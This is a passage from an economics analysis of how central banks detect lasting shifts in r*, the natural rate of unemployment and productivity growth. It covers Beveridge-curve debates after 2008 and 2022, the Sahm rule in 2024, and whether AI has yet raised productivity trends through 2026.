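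The windows also cover only 75 of the 1,431 trading days in the sample. Investors learn about AI from company earnings, data-centre contracts and their own use of it, and most of that news arrives on other days. Professional forecasters took about five years to accept the productivity acceleration of the 1990s. If bond investors corrected 5 percent of the error in their beliefs each quarter, they would make only about 6 percent of the full correction during the 75 days. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that news about AI may spread gradually, but point out that investors with money at stake have good reason to react quickly.

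Slow learning could explain why none of the rise occurred in the windows, but not why r* fell during them. The estimates of that fall are not very precise. For the first term structure model in the table, the reported t-statistic implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.54 points to zero.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used longer windows, of 31 and 61 days, and also found that long-term yields fell after major AI releases. This is some evidence against the idea that three days are too short. But longer windows also pick up a lot of other news, which they can only partly control for. With 26 releases, 61-day windows would add up to 1,586 days, although only 1,034 days separate the first release from the last, so the windows would overlap so much that they would mostly measure the general trend in yields.

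The timing is a better reason to doubt that AI caused most of the rise. The four estimates rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Real interest rates also rose in most advanced economies, including many with much less AI investment than the United States.

Part of the rise was also a recovery from unusually low levels during the pandemic. Cho and Williams found that between the third quarter of 2018 and early 2025, r* fell by 0.1 points in the first model in the table and rose by half a point in the second. A central bank that measured from 2018 would have a much smaller increase to explain. AI could have added a few tenths of a point since 2023, but neither the event study nor the Laubach-Williams model would be able to confirm it.

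## False alarms about structural unemployment after 2008 and after the pandemic

In the 1970s and the 1990s, policymakers took years to accept that something lasting had changed. After the 2008 financial crisis and again after the pandemic, some prominent economists made the opposite mistake. They saw the job vacancy rate and the unemployment rate depart from their usual relationship, known as the Beveridge curve, and concluded that the natural rate of unemployment, u*, had risen by more than it probably had. The Beveridge curve is also an obvious place to look for signs that AI is displacing workers.

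### The Beveridge curve

When employers want more workers, vacancies rise and unemployment falls. In a recession the reverse happens, so a chart of vacancies against unemployment slopes downwards. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us*, derive the curve from flows of people. Each month a fraction s of employed people become unemployed (the separation rate), and a fraction f of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal:

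u = s ÷ (s + f)

The job-finding rate f depends on tightness, the number of vacancies (v) per unemployed person:

f = μ × (v/u)^σ

Here μ is matching efficiency, which falls if the unemployed lack the skills employers want or search less hard, and σ measures how much extra vacancies help people find jobs. Using American data from 2009 to 2019, Figura and Waller estimated μ at 0.27 and σ at 0.3. With one vacancy per unemployed person, 27 percent of the unemployed would find work each month.

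The table applies their formula with a separation rate of 1.1 percent a month. All figures are in percent.

| Vacancy rate | Unemployment, normal matching | Unemployment, matching efficiency a fifth lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 2.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

Reading down a column shows a movement along the curve, which normally reflects a change in labour demand. Reading across a row shows an outward shift, with more unemployment at the same vacancy rate. The curve also bends, so a 2.4-point fall in the vacancy rate adds only 0.6 points to unemployment when the vacancy rate starts at 7 percent, but 1.3 points when it starts at 4.6 percent. At 7 percent there are more than two vacancies for each unemployed person, so employers are competing for the same few people and removing some vacancies hardly reduces hiring.

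A higher separation rate also shifts the curve outwards. In this formula, unemployment depends on s and μ only through their ratio, so it doesn't change if both fall by a fifth.

*A Rising Natural Rate of Unemployment* (Daly, Hobijn and colleagues, 2011) points out that the data usually trace a loop over a business cycle. Layoffs push the Beveridge curve outward at the start of a recession, and it moves back during the recovery as layoffs fade and firms hire again. An economist who looks at the data halfway through the loop sees an outward shift that will mostly reverse.

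### From a shifted curve to an estimate of u*

The Beveridge curve alone does not determine u*, because it gives a different unemployment rate for every vacancy rate. The simplest solution is to assume that the normal vacancy rate has not changed. Before the recession, a vacancy rate of 3 percent corresponded to a u* of about 5 percent. On the curve that Daly and colleagues estimated in 2011, the same vacancy rate corresponded to unemployment of 6.4 percent.

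They treated 6.4 percent as an upper bound because firms post more vacancies when unemployment is higher, since each vacancy is then easier and cheaper to fill. The extra vacancies move the economy up the shifted curve, to a lower unemployment rate. Daly and colleagues estimated this response by comparing past vacancy rates with the CBO's estimates of u*, and found that each extra percentage point of u* went with a vacancy rate about 1.1 points higher. Allowing for that response lowered their estimate of u* to 5.4 percent. Their preferred estimate was the midpoint of 5.4 and 6.4 percent, 5.9 percent.

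This conversion is fragile because it takes the firms' response from older estimates of u*, so any error in those carries over into the new one. The size of the shift was also unstable. The gap between actual unemployment and the old curve fell from over 3 points to about 2 within a few months around the start of 2011, and was 2.6 points in June. In earlier decades, u* had moved only about half as much as the curve.

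### The mismatch diagnosis after 2008

American unemployment peaked at about 10 percent in October 2009 and was still 9.5 percent in July 2010. In *Inside the FOMC*, a speech he gave as president of the Minneapolis Fed, Kocherlakota (2010) blamed much of this on mismatch between workers and jobs. The vacancy rate had risen by about a fifth in a year, yet unemployment had gone up slightly. If vacancies and unemployment had kept the relationship they had from 2000 to mid-2008, a vacancy rate of 2.2 percent would have meant unemployment of about 6.5 percent. He attributed the other three percentage points to mismatch and argued that the Fed could do little about them, since it could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers.

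Raising the estimate of u* from 5 to 8 percent would have changed policy a lot. With r* at 2 percent, inflation at 1 percent and unemployment at 9.5 percent, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of minus 2 percent if u* is 5 percent and 1 percent if u* is 8 percent. At the higher estimate, the Fed would have had a case for raising rates from near zero while almost a tenth of the labour force was unemployed.

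Most other estimates were lower. Roth (2010), in *What's a realistic 'normal' unemployment rate?*, reported that Fed officials expected unemployment to settle between 5 and 6 percent. Weidner and Williams (2011), in *What Is the New Normal Unemployment Rate?*, thought the normal rate might have risen to 6.7 percent, but expected much of the increase to be temporary. A Federal Reserve (2011) memo for the rate-setting committee cited the economist Gadi Barlevy, who estimated that unemployment after a full adjustment would be below 7.8 percent, even under an assumption the memo called probably unrealistic. Barlevy also found that the type of mismatch model Kocherlakota had used predicted too few vacancies in earlier episodes as well, so its poor fit in 2010 was weaker evidence that something new was happening.

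Direct measures of mismatch gave some support to Kocherlakota's diagnosis. Daly and colleagues cite research that compared the industries and occupations of unemployed workers with those of job vacancies. Mismatch accounted for 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points of the rise in unemployment, almost none of it because people lived away from the available jobs. But this measure began to fall in 2010, as it would if the mismatch were cyclical. The collapse of construction also explained little. There were about 1.25 million more unemployed construction workers than usual, and if half of them could find other work, the rest would add only about 0.4 points to structural unemployment. Congress had also extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks, which may have lengthened job searches, but the extensions were due to expire.

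Yellen, then vice chair of the Fed, said in April 2012 that if firms cannot find suitable workers, vacancies should rise along with unemployment. In June 2011 the vacancy rate was 2.3 percent, well below its pre-recession average. This is good evidence that demand was weak, though it does not rule out some mismatch between workers and jobs.

Kocherlakota changed his mind within about two years. In September 2012 he called for very low interest rates until unemployment fell to 5.5 percent, provided inflation stayed close to target. In *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors* (2016), he wrote that his concerns about mismatch had been "largely misplaced". Inflation had softened in 2011 instead of rising, and the Stanford economist Edward Lazear had reviewed the research and found little support for those concerns. Kocherlakota also thought his error had done little damage because the rest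 of the committee had outweighed his view.

### Why the estimates of u* came down

In 2018 unemployment fell below 4 percent, and it stayed near fifty-year lows for about two years. In *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Powell (2020) said that Fed officials had lowered their estimates of u\* as unemployment fell and inflation remained subdued. In *The Federal Reserve's New Monetary Policy Framework*, Clarida (2020) noted that the CBO and professional forecasters had lowered theirs for the same reason. In *A Unified Approach to Measuring u\**, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2019) estimated u\* using both inflation and flows into and out of unemployment.

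| Date of estimate | Source | u* |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Fed officials' range, from Roth | 5–6% |
| February 2011 | Weidner and Williams | Up to 6.7% |
| September 2011 | Daly and colleagues | 5.9% (range 5.4–6.4%) |
| January 2012 | Fed officials' median, from Clarida | 5.5% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | Crump and colleagues | 4.1% (68% interval 3.5–4.5%) |
| June 2020 | Fed officials' median, from Clarida | 4.1% |

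As in the 1990s, officials lowered their estimates largely because unemployment had fallen without the inflation they expected. Powell also pointed to a flatter Phillips curve as a reason for low inflation, so the lower estimates are not clear evidence about u*.

Kocherlakota had noticed a real change, though. Crump and colleagues estimate that u* rose by about a percentage point after the recession before falling back. Figura and Waller (2024) find in *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us* that matching efficiency dropped around the time of the recession and never recovered. A break test on matching efficiency might well have found a real structural break, but that break did not raise u* lastingly.

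A likely explanation is that fewer people were becoming unemployed. Crump and colleagues find a long decline in the rate at which people enter unemployment, which they attribute to women's stronger attachment to the labour force, less job destruction, and the ageing of workers and firms. Unemployment depends on the ratio of separations to matching efficiency, so fewer separations can offset worse matching, an effect that an economist who watched only the matching process would have missed.

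### The 2022 dispute over vacancies

The American vacancy rate never went above 5 percent between 2000 and 2019, according to the Dallas Fed, but it rose above 7 percent in 2022. Inflation on the price index the Fed targets was close to 7 percent by the second quarter of that year, and most economists agreed that demand for labour had to cool.

In July 2022 Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers published a policy brief with two pessimistic conclusions. They estimated that u* had risen from 3.6 to 4.9 percent during the pandemic, as Macro Hive reported, and they argued that vacancies could not fall much without a large rise in unemployment. Their formula, as Figura and Waller present it, is a rearranged matching equation in which h is the hiring rate:

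u = h ÷ (μ × (v/u)^σ)

They estimated that matching efficiency had fallen by 20 percent. With tightness unchanged, that alone raises unemployment by a quarter, from 3.6 to 4.5 percent. The further rise to 4.9 percent requires about 9 percent more hiring, which they interpreted as a sign that more workers were moving between jobs and industries.

Summers and Domash (2022) also concluded that vacancies had never fallen substantially without a significant increase in unemployment. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* reached the same conclusion from data since 1950. Ball, Leigh and Mishra (2022) likewise thought that the Beveridge curve had shifted unfavourably, and named its position as one of two main factors in how much unemployment would have to rise to reduce inflation.

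Figura, a Fed economist, and Waller, a Fed governor, replied that this history mixes two effects. In a typical recession, falling vacancies move the economy along the curve while rising layoffs push the curve outwards, so vacancies seem to affect unemployment more than they do. Past recessions also began with far fewer vacancies, where the curve is flatter. If layoffs stayed low in 2022, the economy could move down the steep part of the curve.

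They calculated how much unemployment would rise if the vacancy rate fell from 7 percent to its pre-pandemic level of 4.6 percent. The table shows the increase in percentage points under their preferred assumptions and under the least favourable ones they considered.

| Increase in separations | Preferred: σ of 0.3, matching efficiency 10% lower | Least favourable: σ of 0.45, matching efficiency 20% lower |
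|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 50%, as in 2007–09 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Layoffs therefore mattered far more than the disputed parameters. Figura and Waller thought layoffs would stay low because demand for labour would still be strong at a vacancy rate of 4.6 percent. This judgement did not come from the model, and they acknowledged that such a large fall in vacancies without a recession would be unprecedented.

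They also objected that Blanchard and his co-authors counted hiring twice. If matching improves, firms hire more people from the same pools of vacancies and unemployed workers. The formula would count those extra hires both as better matching and as more movement between jobs, even if no such movement had occurred. Blanchard and his co-authors responded on 1 August by again dismissing a soft landing as unfeasible, according to Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers clash with Fed over soft landing*.

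### The outcome by 2024

The vacancy rate fell by a third, from 7.4 percent to 4.9 percent in July 2024, while unemployment rose by only half a percentage point, according to Payden & Rygel's *US job openings and unemployment* (2024). Inflation had fallen to about 2.5 percent.

Figura and Waller checked their model against data up to September 2023. It predicted a 0.6 percentage point rise in unemployment since early 2022, but the actual rise was 0.2 points, mainly because separations had fallen slightly. They found the same pattern in American regions and in other advanced economies where vacancies had surged, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

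This refutes the claim that vacancies could not fall without a large rise in unemployment. The claim about u* is harder to judge. Inflation fell by more than four points while unemployment stayed below 4.9 percent, but that does not prove u* was below 4.9 percent. With the Phillips curve slopes in the Fed's older models, unemployment one point below u* adds only a quarter to half a point to inflation each year, and the end of pandemic shortages could easily have outweighed that.

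The Beveridge curve gives a better indication. If matching efficiency is 10 percent below its pre-pandemic level, Figura and Waller's 2022 formula gives unemployment of 3.6 percent at a vacancy rate of 7 percent and 4.1 percent at a vacancy rate of 4.9 percent. Actual unemployment at those vacancy rates was 3.7 percent in April 2022 and about 4.1 percent in mid-2024. Both points are close to a single curve, on which matching efficiency has fallen half as much as Blanchard and his co-authors estimated. At unchanged tightness, that fall raises u* from 3.6 to about 4.0 percent. Blanchard and his co-authors therefore probably overestimated the shift, which weakens the case that a large shift occurred and then reversed. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the separation rate did not change.

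Some of the apparent shift was temporary, however. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, the vacancy rate stayed at around 7 percent while unemployment fell from 4.2 to 3.8 percent. Unemployment was still falling in response to the earlier surge in vacancies, which made the curve look further out than it was. Barlevy and three co-authors argue that the curve also shifted temporarily because more people with jobs were looking for new ones during the pandemic. Those people took some of the vacancies that the unemployed would otherwise have filled, so matching looked less efficient until job search by employed people returned to normal.

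On its own, an outward shift in the Beveridge curve is weak evidence of a lasting rise in u*, because such shifts are much more common than lasting rises. If one labour market upheaval in five brings a lasting rise, and the curve shifts outwards in all of those and in half of the others, then two out of three shifts are false alarms. Displacement by AI could also start by shifting the curve outwards, through extra layoffs or worse matching, and for the first year or two it might look much like 2010.

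### The Sahm rule's signal in 2024

The Sahm rule, named after former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm, signals that a recession has probably begun when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the past year. NewsNation's *Underwhelming jobs report* says the rule had given an early signal in every recession since 1970, with only two false positives since 1959.

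The jobs report of 2 August 2024 triggered the Sahm rule, a recession indicator. Unemployment had risen to 4.3 percent in July, and employers had added 114,000 jobs when forecasters expected 175,000, according to Fox Business' *The July jobs report just triggered a reliable recession indicator*. The three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13 percent, compared with a low of 3.60 percent, which gave a reading of 0.53 percentage points. Share prices fell sharply. But by April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, and GDP had kept growing, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026).

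A week earlier, Sahm had warned that immigration and the pandemic's effects on labour supply were making the rule overstate the weakness of the labour market (Fortune, 2024). Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work. In a labour force of 1,000 with 36 people unemployed, the rate is 3.6 percent. If six more people arrive and start looking, it rises to almost 4.2 percent, and the rule soon signals a recession even though nobody has lost a job.

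Chief Investment Officer's *Labor Picture Less Worrisome Than It Appears* attributed 32 percent of the past year's rise in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the labour force, twice the historical average. Without them, the increase was about 0.36 percentage points, compared with about 0.42 in a typical episode that just reaches the rule's threshold. The rule would therefore probably not have signalled a recession if labour supply had followed its usual pattern. But the margin is small, and part of the entrants' unemployment also reflected weaker demand, since entrants find work faster when firms are hiring freely.

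The rule correctly detected a rise in unemployment but could not show the cause. Its fixed threshold also makes a small difference look decisive. Employ America questioned whether a reading that is above 0.5 only after rounding should matter. Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez avoid this problem by converting their own indicator into a probability of recession, which depends on where the reading falls between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

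Changes in labour supply can also keep the Sahm reading low when hiring is very weak. If immigration falls and the labour force stops growing, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sahm was concerned policymakers who watch only for the technical signs of a downturn might overlook people who cannot find work.

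## Looking for AI in productivity data, 2023 to 2026

American output per hour has grown by 2.85 percent a year since the first quarter of 2023, just after the first widely used AI tools arrived. The average over the past ten years is 2.15 percent. Most of the increase disappears after one adjustment, so it may not be the acceleration that AI enthusiasts predicted. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) compares labour productivity with two versions of total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the effect of growth in labour and capital. The figures are annual averages in percent, with the difference in percentage points.

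| Measure | Full historical sample | Last ten years | Since early 2023 | Difference from ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.31 | 2.15 | 2.85 | +0.70 |
| TFP | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.58 | +0.49 |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.16 | +0.05 |

The last row removes the effect of utilisation, which is how hard firms work the people and machines they already have.

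Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, used the same dataset through the second quarter of 2026 and found still slower growth, at 2.5 percent a year in output per hour and 0.7 percent in adjusted TFP. The averages in the table appear to stop at the end of 2025, because excluding the first two quarters of 2026 raises Li's figures to about 2.8 and 1.2 percent. If so, two weak quarters out of fourteen lowered estimated adjusted TFP growth by about two-fifths.

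Li also compares the recent period with two earlier ones. Output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022, so the recent rate is about midway between them. Recent adjusted TFP growth is much closer to the 0.5 percent of 2005 to 2022 than to the 2 percent of 1996 to 2004.

The latest quarterly release, on 5 November 2026, showed US productivity growing at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and labour costs per unit of output falling at a rate of 0.7 percent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3 percent. Overall productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The quarterly and yearly figures often differ. In the first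 quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.9 percent higher than a year earlier but had grown at an annual rate of just 0.8 percent since the previous quarter, according to Fleming's *Q1 2026*.

### How hard people and machines are working

A café with four staff might serve 40 customers an hour on a quiet morning and 60 on a busy one. Output per hour rises by half, although the café has no new technology and the staff are no more skilled. The same happens across an economy when demand is strong. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates changes in utilisation, meaning workers' effort and the hours machines run, and subtracts their effect from TFP. Nobody records effort directly, so the method infers utilisation largely from hours per worker, on the assumption that firms short of capacity raise hours and effort together.

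In these data, output per hour grew by about 2 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. Higher utilisation contributed about 1.5 points, and more capital per worker and a more skilled workforce together contributed about 1 point. That leaves −0.4 points for adjusted TFP. Most of this growth can't continue, because firms can't work the same people and machines harder every year.

AI may still have had an effect. When a company buys servers for AI, the statistics count them as capital, so their ordinary contribution raises labour productivity but not TFP. An AI investment boom should therefore first make labour productivity grow faster than TFP, and the data show this pattern. Growth from added capital lasts only while capital per worker keeps rising, and Musalem expects it to be less persistent than growth from better technology.

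Quarterly changes in the adjusted series are also hard to take literally. The series fell at annual rates of more than 2 percent in both the first and second quarters of 2026, and firms do not lose productive know-how that quickly. Some of the fall is probably noise, and some may come from the utilisation estimate. If uncertainty about AI has led firms to lengthen hours instead of hiring, hours per worker may no longer track effort as they used to. The San Francisco Fed notes that its quarterly series omits the original method's corrections for imperfect competition and for movements of resources between industries.

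If AI were behind the acceleration, the industries that use it most should account for more of the growth than before. AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. The contribution of professional services rose more than any other industry's, but the other three showed no similar increase. This is weak support for AI as the main cause, though output is difficult to measure in all four industries.

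### The Kahn-Rich model's estimates

James Kahn and Robert Rich describe a recent version of their regime-switching model in the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). Trend productivity growth is 3.0 percent a year in the high-growth state and 1.3 percent in the low-growth state. Besides productivity, the model uses real wages and real consumption per hour worked, because both should follow productivity in the long run. Pay can rise faster when workers produce more, and households spend more when they expect the improvement to last. The model also uses hours worked relative to trend to help account for the business cycle.

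Kahn and Rich tested the model around two known shifts in productivity growth, using only the data available each August. The model now dates the acceleration to 1997. Its estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998 and was close to the hindsight estimate by 1999. After the 2005 slowdown, the probability fell distinctly in 2006 and was close to the hindsight estimate by 2007.

Kahn and Rich's published findings at the time were less impressive. In November 2006, *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* reported that the productivity trend remained strong despite weak recent data, more than a year after the date Kahn and Rich now give for the slowdown. Tests made afterwards tend to make a model look better than it is, because its builders know which dates matter. The model has also given false signals, mainly around turning points such as the 2007–09 recession.

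The model's response to the current upswing shows how much such estimates depend on data revisions. Productivity grew at an average annual rate of 3.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, yet in August 2024 the model still indicated low trend growth. Three months later, its estimate of the probability of high growth was 41 percent. One more quarter of data had arrived, but the estimate changed mainly because statisticians had revised the national accounts back to 2018. The revision raised annual growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.28 for the consumption series and 0.35 for real hourly pay. Wages and consumption may therefore have raised the probability more than productivity did.

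The table compares that reading with later ones. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a different regime-switching model, by Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes, separately to labour productivity and adjusted TFP. St. Louis Fed staff produced the last reading for Musalem's speech, using the Kahn-Rich approach.

| Model | Data up to | Probability of high growth |
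|---|---|---|
| Kahn-Rich | Third quarter of 2024 | 41% |
| Foerster-Matthes, labour productivity | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57% |
| Foerster-Matthes, adjusted TFP | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 21% |
| Kahn-Rich approach, St. Louis Fed | First quarter of 2026 | 25% |

The same model gives 57 or 21 percent depending on the productivity series, so a central bank could support either view by choosing which series to use.

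A rough calculation can extend the last reading, a probability of 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), to the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that quarterly productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Growth of 2.1 percent, the revised second-quarter figure, is about equally likely under either trend, so it barely changes the probability. Growth of 3.6 percent, the third-quarter figure, is about 1.3 times as likely under the high trend, which raises the probability to about 30 percent. The third-quarter figure will probably be revised up, because *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports that statisticians have since raised GDP growth for the quarter by 0.9 points to 4.3 percent. If hours stay as reported, productivity growth would be between 4.5 and 5 percent and the probability about 35 percent. The full model could give a different answer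 because it also uses pay, consumption and hours.

Readings below 50 percent don't rule out a boom. When the San Francisco Fed economists used only data through 1997, both probabilities were rising but neither was decisive, and labour productivity gave the more optimistic signal, as it does now. They see this parallel as a reason for cautious optimism. I would not give it much weight, because heavy investment can make labour productivity grow faster than TFP whether or not the investment pays off.

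AI could also weaken the Kahn-Rich model's advantage over simpler ones, because the model relies on pay and productivity rising together. If firms replaced workers with software and kept most of the gain as profit, real wages would grow slowly even as productivity grew quickly. The model's estimated probability of high growth could then stay low although productivity had accelerated.

### The productivity J-curve

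New technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each produce one unit an hour. It moves five of them from production to retraining colleagues and redesigning procedures around AI. Output falls to 95 units an hour while total hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. But the new skills and procedures will raise output for years. Economists call them intangible capital, and official output statistics leave out much of the work that creates it.

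Later, the five return to production and everyone produces 1.1 units an hour. Output is 110, so measured productivity has risen almost 16 percent from its low point, although the lasting improvement is only 10 percent. Statistics that omit intangible investment understate the technology's benefit at first and later overstate its growth. Plotted over time, measured productivity relative to its true level dips and then rises in a J shape.

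In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, which includes this mechanism, a 1 percent improvement in the available technology first lowers measured TFP by about 0.4 percent. The level of adjusted TFP fell by about 1.1 percent in the first half of 2026. For the J-curve to explain that whole fall, the technology would have had to improve by nearly 3 percent almost at once. Noise is a simpler explanation for most of it.

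A dip of 0.4 percent within one quarter is 1.6 points at an annual rate. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.05 would lower its estimate of trend growth by 0.08 points. This error is small, but the central bank would lose time, because the estimate could start to reflect the improvement only after output recovered.

The J-curve could explain almost any disappointing figure. Low TFP growth could mean that AI isn't very useful, or that firms are still preparing to use it. Separate evidence that firms are making large unmeasured investments would help distinguish the two. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Most adopters rent the intangible capital they need from outside suppliers instead of building their own. The suppliers' sales appear in the national accounts,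 so renting leaves less investment unmeasured. This suggests that the J-curve has been fairly small so far, although it could grow if firms reorganise around AI.

The executives also reported larger productivity gains than their firms' figures showed. The executives may be too optimistic, or the gains may be real but hard to measure because they came mainly from innovation and demand rather than lower costs. Daly said in February 2026 that most studies of the whole economy had found only a limited effect, and that it might be too early to see one.

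Productivity gains at individual firms can also shrink in the aggregate. Musalem cites the economist William Baumol's argument that when one industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and workers and spending often shift to industries where productivity grows slowly. If AI made legal documents very cheap, people might spend the savings on restaurant meals and care for elderly relatives. Legal work would then make up a smaller part of the economy, so its productivity gains would add less to the total.

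### Service quality and late revisions

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so any improvement in quality that the index misses is also missing from measured productivity. Suppose an accounting firm's sales rise by 2 percent and its fees by 3 percent, with no change in hours. Measured output and productivity both fall by about 1 percent. If AI has also made the advice 2 percent better, the quality-adjusted price rose by only 1 percent, and productivity actually rose by about 1 percent. The same error also gives the central bank an inflation rate for that service that is 2 percentage points too high.

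The Cleveland Fed article cites research indicating that such errors are likely to be worst in services that rely heavily on information technology, such as banking. These services are also among the heaviest users of AI. As in the 1990s, understatement could hide an acceleration in productivity only if it were growing. Kahn and Rich concede that if the understatement has grown since 2005, their model could have missed a return to faster growth.

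Revisions can be large even within a few months. On 6 August, Newsroom America reported productivity growth of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026. By 5 November the figure was 2.1 percent, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that the more important revisions typically come several years after the first release. They also found that estimates of the current trend change even more when data for later quarters arrive than when past data are revised, much like the output gap estimates of earlier decades. A central bank therefore has to wait for later quarters to judge the current trend.

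### The shortest possible delay

How long should the wait be? The mathematician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how fast any method can detect a sudden change if it must keep false alarms rare. For a lasting shift in average growth, his result is:

delay ≈ ln(T) ÷ K, where K = shift² ÷ (2 × noise²)

T is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and K is the average evidence that one new observation provides after the shift. With noise of 3 points a quarter and a shift of 1.5 points, K is 2.25 ÷ 18 = 0.125, so a typical quarter multiplies the odds in favour of a shift by about 1.13. If the central bank accepts one false alarm every 100 quarters (T = 100), the odds need to reach about 100 to 1, which takes 37 quarters. A 5-point shift has a K of 1.39 and takes about 3 quarters to detect.

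The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. At one every 100 quarters, it is too pessimistic about small shifts. Weak evidence builds up slowly by chance as well, so the bank can use a lower threshold without more false alarms. A standard correction by David Siegmund first finds the threshold b that gives the chosen false alarm rate, then the delay:

T = (e^b − b − 1) ÷ K

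delay = (b − 1 + e^(−b)) ÷ K

For a 1.5-point shift, b is about 2.8 and the delay falls from 37 quarters to 15. The table gives both versions, in quarters.

| Shift in annual growth | Lorden's formula | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 83 | 23 |
| 1.5 points | 37 | 15 |
| 2 points | 21 | 10 |
| 3 points | 9 | 6 |
| 5 points | 3 | 3 |
| 8 points | 1 | 1 |

Quarterly noise of 3 points fits the historical record. Annual productivity growth has varied around its trend by about 1.5 points, and averaging four independent quarters halves the noise, so annual noise of 1.5 points corresponds to quarterly noise of 3 points. The four latest quarters in the San Francisco Fed's data have a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, but with so few observations the true standard deviation could be from about 1 to 7 points. If quarterly noise were 2 points, the corrected delay for a 1.5-point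 shift would be 9 quarters.

These delays apply if the analyst knows the old trend and the size of the shift, noise is normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter, and the data are never revised. Real conditions are mostly worse. Business cycles produce runs of high or low growth that look like shifts, and avoiding false alarms from them takes more time. A method that combines several series, as the Kahn-Rich model does, could detect a shift sooner than the table shows.

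The assumption of a sudden shift matters most for AI because firms will probably adopt it over years. If growth rose by a quarter of a point each quarter until it was 5 points higher, even a method designed for that path would need about 16 quarters to collect the evidence that Lorden's formula requires. By then, growth would be 4 points faster.

Output per hour grew by an average of 2.5 percent over the 14 quarters to mid-2026. With quarterly noise of 3 points, the standard error of that average is 3 ÷ √14, or 0.8 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.1 percent. The interval excludes a lasting rise to 6 or 7 percent that began in 2023, but it includes both the slow trend of 2005–2022 and the fast trend of 1996–2004, so the recent figures can't distinguish between those two trends.

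Longer averages take even more time to reflect a change in trend. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026), Daly showed a ten-year moving average of productivity growth and said AI's effect did not yet look as large as electrification's. But even a 1.5-percentage-point rise in trend growth at the start of 2023 would have added less than 0.6 points to a ten-year average by late 2026.

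Forecasts of AI's eventual effect cover the table's whole range and beyond. The Cleveland Fed article cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1 points a year, which quarterly data could never reveal. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the 10 percent or more that some AI company leaders predict. Their baseline implies a rise in productivity growth of 2 to 3 points if trend GDP growth is 2 percent and hours grow as before. A central bank could detect a sudden shift of that size in six to ten quarters, while double-digit growth would be obvious within two.

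### Large jumps with more than one explanation

A central bank could easily detect a very large break, but detecting it would not identify the cause. When employment collapsed in 2020, many of the people who lost their jobs worked in low-paid services. Average output per hour rose because those workers were no longer in the average. In 2021 the Kahn-Rich model gave some indication of a shift to high growth, but Kahn and Rich attribute that signal to the swings in employment. It had faded by 2022, when more of those workers had returned.

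Output per hour could rise abruptly if AI displaced office workers, or if firms cut staff faster than production in a recession. Productivity rises by about 5 percent whether firms produce 5 percent more in the same hours or the same amount in 5 percent fewer hours. In the first case, the economy can grow faster without losing jobs. In the second, people are out of work, and the central bank has to decide whether u* has risen or demand is too weak. Only data on hiring, hours and pay can show which of these is happening.

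## Looking for AI in employment data, 2022 to 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, quotes an economist who called the report "a shocker". Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes another who called it "awesomely strong", because an economy can hardly add jobs when almost everyone who wants to work is already employed.

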